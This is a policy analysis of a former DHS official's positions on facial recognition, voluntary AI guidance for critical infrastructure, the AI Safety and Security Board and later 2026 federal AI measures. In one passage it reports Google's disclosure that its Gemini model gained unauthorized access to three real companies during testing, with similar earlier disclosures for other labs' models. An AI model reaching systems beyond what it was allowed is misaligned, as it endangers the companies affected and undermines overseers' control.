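Alex Howard, an audience member at State of the Net, told Silvers that he had not found the fentanyl work among the AI uses on DHS's website and wanted the department to explain it. He also asked whether DHS would ever suspend its use of facial recognition if it saw widespread problems.

Silvers readily agreed that DHS should explain its uses of AI better. He said of public trust that "if that collapses, a lot else will collapse with it". He said travelers overwhelmingly liked facial recognition because it was fast. He also said that DHS deleted the data automatically, kept it very briefly if at all unless an investigation needed it, and audited the systems, and that independent checks would verify that the department kept its promises. He acknowledged that the technology could be a tool of repression "in the wrong hands". He never said what would lead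 DHS to impose a moratorium.

Howard was right to worry about disclosure. DHS (2024) published an updated inventory of its AI uses two days before Silvers left and said it was exceeding government-wide standards. Two months later, the inspector general reported that DHS had initially left 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system, out of its mandatory reporting, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). GAO found that the January 2026 inventory contained the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the inventory's entries give little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform.

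Silvers's claim about deletion was accurate for the normal process but left out an important exception. At a standard airport checkpoint, a camera photographs the traveler and software compares the picture with the photo on their ID. DHS said it deleted citizens' images within 12 hours and often kept those of noncitizens for up to 14 days, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. An inspector general's audit in September 2026 found no problems with routine deletion at these checkpoints, Bureaucracy Times reports.

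The audit also found that the company supplying the checkpoint machines could extract images of passports and driver's licenses when it fixed or updated the machines. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, did not know when this happened. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) reports the same finding. TSA had no log of the transfers and could not confirm that the company had deleted its copies.

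DHS had reason to expect this problem. DHS OIG (2020), an earlier report by the inspector general, found that a subcontractor had copied travelers' images from a border pilot to its own network without CBP's knowledge. A data breach followed in 2019. Automatic deletion doesn't protect images if a contractor has made copies the department doesn't know about.

The independent checks that Silvers described were also slow to reach TSA. The inspector general announced the audit in January 2025, almost a year after Silvers's answer, and informed a senator who had requested a review (DHS OIG, 2025). In May 2025 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that DHS's privacy officer had not done a required review of the program, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025).

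The audit eventually exposed a serious problem, so the checks had some value. But the inspector general classified the details of covert tests of whether the machines catch fake IDs. Travelers therefore cannot judge whether the benefit justifies the risk to their data.

Silvers cited no survey for his claim that travelers liked the technology. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, collected 420 reports from travelers at 91 airports. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology*, 99% received no spoken notice that they could opt out, and about half did not report seeing a sign. People with complaints were probably more likely to send a report, so these percentages may not hold for travelers generally. But if many people don't know they can refuse, high use of the system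 is poor evidence that they like it.

DHS's practice moved further from Silvers's description after he left. A 2023 directive had barred the department from using facial recognition for wide-scale monitoring or as the sole basis for civil enforcement. DHS removed it from its website soon after February 14, 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. The oversight board's staff could not determine whether the directive still applied.

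ICE officers now use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. People may not decline a scan, and DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of citizens, according to a DHS document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. The advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026) says in a fact sheet that federal agents have used the app more than 100,000 times. ICE also plans a face-scanning app for local police who help it enforce immigration law, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

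Silvers was describing the policy of the time in his 2024 answer, and his example was traveler screening, so none of this makes the answer dishonest. But he presented the safeguards as a reason to trust DHS with the technology, and many of them were policies that his successors could change without asking Congress.

### Competition with China

Silvers also had a strategic reason to favor AI. At State of the Net, he said that the American lead over China was "not the kind of lead where you can grow complacent", and that the government should therefore consider the strength of the American AI industry when it makes policy.

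This is a good reason to avoid pointless burdens on AI companies, but it does not show which burdens are pointless. A rule about how long TSA may keep a passenger's photo would hardly slow a laboratory training a new model. Silvers himself mentioned that China had introduced AI regulations, so he evidently thought a country could regulate AI and still compete.

His judgment of the race has held up. American companies were still ahead in 2026, probably by months rather than years. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was only months behind in hacking ability, though the gap may be different in other skills.

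In January 2025, a month after leaving DHS, Silvers applied the same concern to the Gulf states. He told The Circuit, in *Gulf states need 'guardrails' to keep U.S. technology secure*, that Gulf money could help build American data centers and spread American AI to emerging markets. In return, he expected the United States to require measures to keep critical technology and data away from the Chinese government. He had been DHS's senior representative on the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, and he expected the Trump administration to use the committee "with a very strong hand".

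## Voluntary guidance and regulation for critical infrastructure

For critical infrastructure, Silvers wanted the government to give companies advice first and leave binding rules for later.

Guidance is advice that a power company may ignore. A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise, which a government can publicize but not enforce. Breaking a binding rule carries a legal penalty. A regulator can turn guidance into a rule, and a company that writes a promise into a contract has to keep it. The commitments Silvers had in mind were safety promises that 15 AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

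### One position or a shift

In October 2023 Silvers promised guidance for infrastructure companies and, if Nextgov paraphrased him correctly, expected mandatory safety baselines to follow. According to the State of the Net transcript, in February 2024 he spoke of "encouraging voluntary commitments by the leading companies" and of being humble about what global governance should look like. In May he told Worth that the United States, unlike the European Union with its AI Act, was concentrating on voluntary agreements, but that regulation of "some elements" of AI was probably inevitable.

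Silvers seems to have held the same position throughout. The question Silvers was answering in February, about joining a world body for AI, mostly explains the apparent retreat. Someone can be humble about a world body and still want safety rules for American water companies. Earlier in the same conversation, Silvers had said that governments would have to decide how to "set rules of the road".

Silvers's position is also vague enough that it would be hard to tell if he changed it. In his surviving remarks, he did not say which elements of AI the government should regulate or what would show that voluntary agreements had failed. An official who wanted rules the following year could have given Worth the same answer as one who hoped to delay them for a decade.

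### What operators should do

According to Federal News Network, Silvers wanted companies that used AI to run the grid, the water supply or hospitals to test and audit it adequately and make sure it would fail safely. He also wanted them to consider which decisions needed a human in the loop.

Power stations on a grid have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at any moment. If production falls short, the frequency of the current drops. If it drops far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Suppose a utility uses an AI system to forecast demand and set the output of power stations. A faulty sensor indicates that a city's demand has halved, so the system cuts output even though customers are using as much electricity as before.

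If the utility has designed for safe failure, simpler software outside the AI system limits how much the AI system can change production in a minute. It also compares the sensor's readings with those of nearby sensors and returns control to the older dispatch program if the frequency drifts. Customers may notice nothing, or one district may lose power for an hour. Much of the appeal of these safeguards is that they work even if nobody understands why the AI system made its mistake.

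The utility tests the system before handing over control. It could run the system alongside its human dispatchers for a year, record what the system would have ordered, and test it on storms, broken sensors and deliberately false data. Auditing continues after the handover, with someone, preferably from outside the team that built the system, checking the logs to see what it did and whether it stayed within its limits.

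A dispatcher cannot approve adjustments that happen every few seconds, and requiring approval would remove most of the benefit of automation. Decisions to cut off service to a neighborhood are rare and serious, and there are usually a few minutes to make them, so a person can decide. Silvers's wording allows for this difference because he wanted human involvement only in "certain kinds of decisions."

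Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, argue that utilities need staff who can run and restart the grid with the AI switched off, and who practice doing so, a requirement Silvers didn't mention. Cilluffo and Sellers are at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies threats to infrastructure. They note that many American utilities already use AI for early warning of equipment problems, but they worry more about AI agents with authority to change equipment settings. In an extreme case, a utility could lose the ability to turn the power back on.

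### Secure by design

A large utility could do all of this, but a rural water district with a handful of employees could not. Silvers therefore advocated security by design, meaning technology companies should do most of the security work before they sell a product. He told Worth that this would take the burden off schools, local water districts, small businesses and consumers, and called it "the long game" for better cybersecurity.

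The argument is strong on efficiency, because a supplier can fix a flaw once for thousands of customers, each of whom would otherwise need an expert. In the grid example, the supplier would ship the system with the limits on production changes already switched on.

Suppliers pay for this work, but much of the benefit goes to others. SC Media reported in May 2024 that CISA's secure by design pledge was voluntary and that no policy enforced it. Chris Krebs, a former director of the agency, named four things that would move companies to act: a voluntary sense of responsibility, lawsuits, regulatory action and legislation. Silvers's own reasoning points toward the last three. A water district that can't secure a product itself probably can't tell which suppliers have secured theirs, so it can't reward the careful ones by buying from them.

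### The case for writing guidance with companies

On different occasions, Silvers argued that the government does not understand AI well enough to write good rules alone, that the companies that build and use AI know more, and that rules that come too early may deter innovation. In his view, government and industry should therefore write guidance together and, for now, leave it voluntary.

"We really have to be humble in the government about our level of understanding," Silvers told the ICIT conference, according to GovCIO Media. He added that DHS and the companies were competing for the same scarce talent. This lack of expertise makes partnership risky too, because an official who knows too little to write a rule may also fail to notice when a company's advice is self-serving. The obvious remedy is to hire people, and Silvers said in February 2024 that DHS was building a team of AI safety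 and security experts.

Since then, the government has lost expertise in a closely related field. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that around 1,000 workers have left CISA. Silvers's premise is probably truer now than when he stated it, but it is a worse excuse for inaction because the government's own budget cuts partly caused the shortage.

AI companies almost certainly know their models best, but they know much less about water pumps and power stations, which is presumably why Silvers wanted infrastructure companies involved too. The more serious objection to relying on companies is that they have their own interests. The AI Safety and Security Board, which DHS set up to advise it, included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and critics worried that it represented only the largest AI companies.

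SC Media reported replies from Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, and Secretary Mayorkas. Chowdhury said the board was "more than just heavy hitters in tech". Mayorkas said the board needed the companies that handle critical data and assets, and also included prominent academics and civil rights leaders. According to the article, he described nearly half the board as "civilians", which is hard to interpret because chief executives are civilians too.

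The number of seats matters less than whether the board could recommend something its largest companies opposed. Mayorkas said that all 23 members supported the framework the board helped write. They may have agreed because the advice was sensible, or because the drafters had removed whatever the companies would have found expensive. The board met in private, so outsiders had little chance of finding out which.

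Worth paraphrases Silvers's concern about innovation, so it's unclear how strongly he put it. A blackout caused by AI might deter utilities from using the technology more than any rule would. The best reply on Silvers's side is that AI rules become outdated quickly. Officials writing a rule in early 2024 would probably have had chatbots in mind and might have overlooked agents that can operate equipment. This is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but it's a weaker objection to a rule about results, such as requiring utilities to be able to keep the power on without AI.

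Even if every premise is right, the argument is a better case for consulting companies than for keeping the guidance voluntary. Officials can draft a document with companies and then make it mandatory, a possibility raised in Executive Order 14110. Voluntary guidance also works only if companies have a reason to follow it. A utility pays for its own testing, while its customers suffer much of the harm from a blackout, so it will tend to test less than the public would want.

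The law firm Morrison Foerster thought DHS's voluntary recommendations might become the industry standard. If they did, customers could write them into contracts, and a utility that ignored them might find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident. Companies may also tell a partner about problems they would hide from a regulator. But according to the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute said at the June 2026 panel on AI and cybersecurity that companies needed legal protection before they would openly share information about flaws. Providing that protection may require legislation, even if cooperation remains voluntary.

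### The two boards

At State of the Net, Silvers said that DHS had modeled the AI Safety and Security Board on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which he called "very successful", but the two boards did different jobs.

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major incidents and made recommendations. The Record compares it loosely to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. In 2023 it was reviewing a Chinese hack of government agencies' Microsoft accounts. In December 2024 it began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies.

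The AI board's duties were "solely advisory in nature", according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). The board could have up to 35 members besides the Secretary, who chaired it without a vote and could dismiss any member. Citing the sensitivity of the subject, he exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory committees to meet in public.

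An investigating board examines something that went wrong and can find a particular company at fault, while an advisory board discusses what might go wrong and no company has to account for its conduct. The advisory form was reasonable in early 2024, when nobody knew of an AI disaster in infrastructure to investigate. By late 2026 there were incidents to examine. Cilluffo and Sellers cite Google's disclosure that its Gemini model had gained unauthorized access to three real companies during testing. Similar disclosures about models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had come earlier.

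### The November 2024 framework

The AI board's main product was a voluntary framework that DHS published a month before Silvers left. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* and Morrison Foerster describe how it divides responsibility among five groups.

| Group | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers of hardware and software, control access, secure data centers |
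| AI developers | Build in security, test for dangerous capabilities and failures, support independent assessment of riskier models |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Cover AI in their cybersecurity, protect customer data, explain how they use AI, monitor it and share results |
| Civil society, including universities and unions | Help develop standards and research ways to test AI for infrastructure |
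| Public sector | Support responsible use, advance safety standards, cooperate with other countries |

The division makes sense because the failure in the grid example could begin in several places. An intruder might get into the cloud provider's computers, the developer might never have tested the system with a broken sensor, or the utility might have switched off the limits. The framework also included AI developers, which was consistent with what Silvers had said in February about the scope of DHS's guidance.

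Some of the advice gives companies a lot of discretion. DHS asked developers to identify AI-generated content where this was "technically feasible and commercially reasonable", and a company can usually cite a commercial reason not to. But the framework, which DHS developed with industry partners, also suggests that government agencies could use laws and regulations to advance AI standards, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

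### The European comparison

The EU had already put similar demands into law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure. Before such a system goes on the market, it needs adequate risk assessment and mitigation, traceable results and appropriate human oversight, according to Morrison Foerster. These requirements are close to Silvers's list of safe failure, auditing and a human in the loop. He and the Europeans disagreed mainly about whether to make such measures mandatory.

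Morrison Foerster considered the American framework more practical, because the EU act leaves companies to work out what its requirements mean for them. An American utility therefore had clearer advice on AI than a European one, but faced no penalty under the framework for ignoring it. Large American power companies must follow binding cybersecurity standards from other regulators, so they were not entirely free to experiment.

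The act was originally due to apply in full within two years. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, so European operators may have to comply with them later than originally planned.

### What survived January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed every member of DHS's advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the dismissals covered both boards.

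The Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members during the Salt Typhoon investigation, leaving its future in question, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A letter to DHS published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but called dismissing the members without replacing them "brash and shortsighted".

DHS then abolished the AI board itself, effective March 7, 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) lists it among eight bodies being terminated. The notice did not abolish the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members DHS had already removed.

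The list does include the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. In *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners*, Friedman (2025) called the council an important way for government and companies to work together on cybersecurity. Its loss may have damaged Silvers's approach more than the loss of the AI board, which was less than a year old, because he had wanted officials "shoulder-to-shoulder" with infrastructure companies as well as AI developers.

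The framework's fate is less clear. Mayorkas had hoped the board would persist and predicted that the framework "will endure". The termination notice does not mention the framework, and companies can still follow its published advice without the board. But Mayorkas had been counting on the board's members to adopt the framework and persuade others to do so, and DHS had disbanded the board.

The voluntary approach does not fully explain this, because a binding rule based only on the president's order could have been undone just as quickly. A law passed by Congress would have been harder to undo.

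### American policy in late 2026

The Trump administration has replaced most of the earlier arrangements but kept the voluntary approach. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on June 2, the president credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". This is a much stronger version of Silvers's concern about innovation. The order also builds on a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026), so the administration also objects to binding state rules.

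The June order sets up a voluntary framework for securely releasing the most advanced models, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The government gets up to 30 days of access to a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

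The order also asks the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse that coordinates scanning for software flaws, "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to Aaj TV's *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026). Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast told the June panel that infrastructure operators also needed early access to the models. She called for a transparent, publicly accountable process for deciding who got access, rather than leaving the decision to individual AI companies alone.

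On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the name refers to AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which is close to what Silvers told Worth two years earlier.

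On December 3, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. These controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

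Silvers also wanted audits, but of the companies that run infrastructure. The accord covers developers, so a utility could still let a well-audited model control its generators without testing the two together. The developers also hire their own auditors, who have some reason not to upset a client. Cilluffo and Sellers credited American developers with restraint but did not think voluntary restraint alone would protect the public. They proposed that independent reviewers examine high-consequence systems before release, and that officials have the authority to limit or suspend development when safeguards don't keep up with the risks.

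Congress may be more willing to legislate from January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and AI guardrails are on their agenda, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). Their bills would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Two of the existing proposals would bring back investigation. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in September that Senator Ed Markey had proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies. In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cybersecurity and AI, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such a board could establish why an AI system had failed at one utility, but Congress or a regulator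 would still have to decide whether other utilities must act on its findings.
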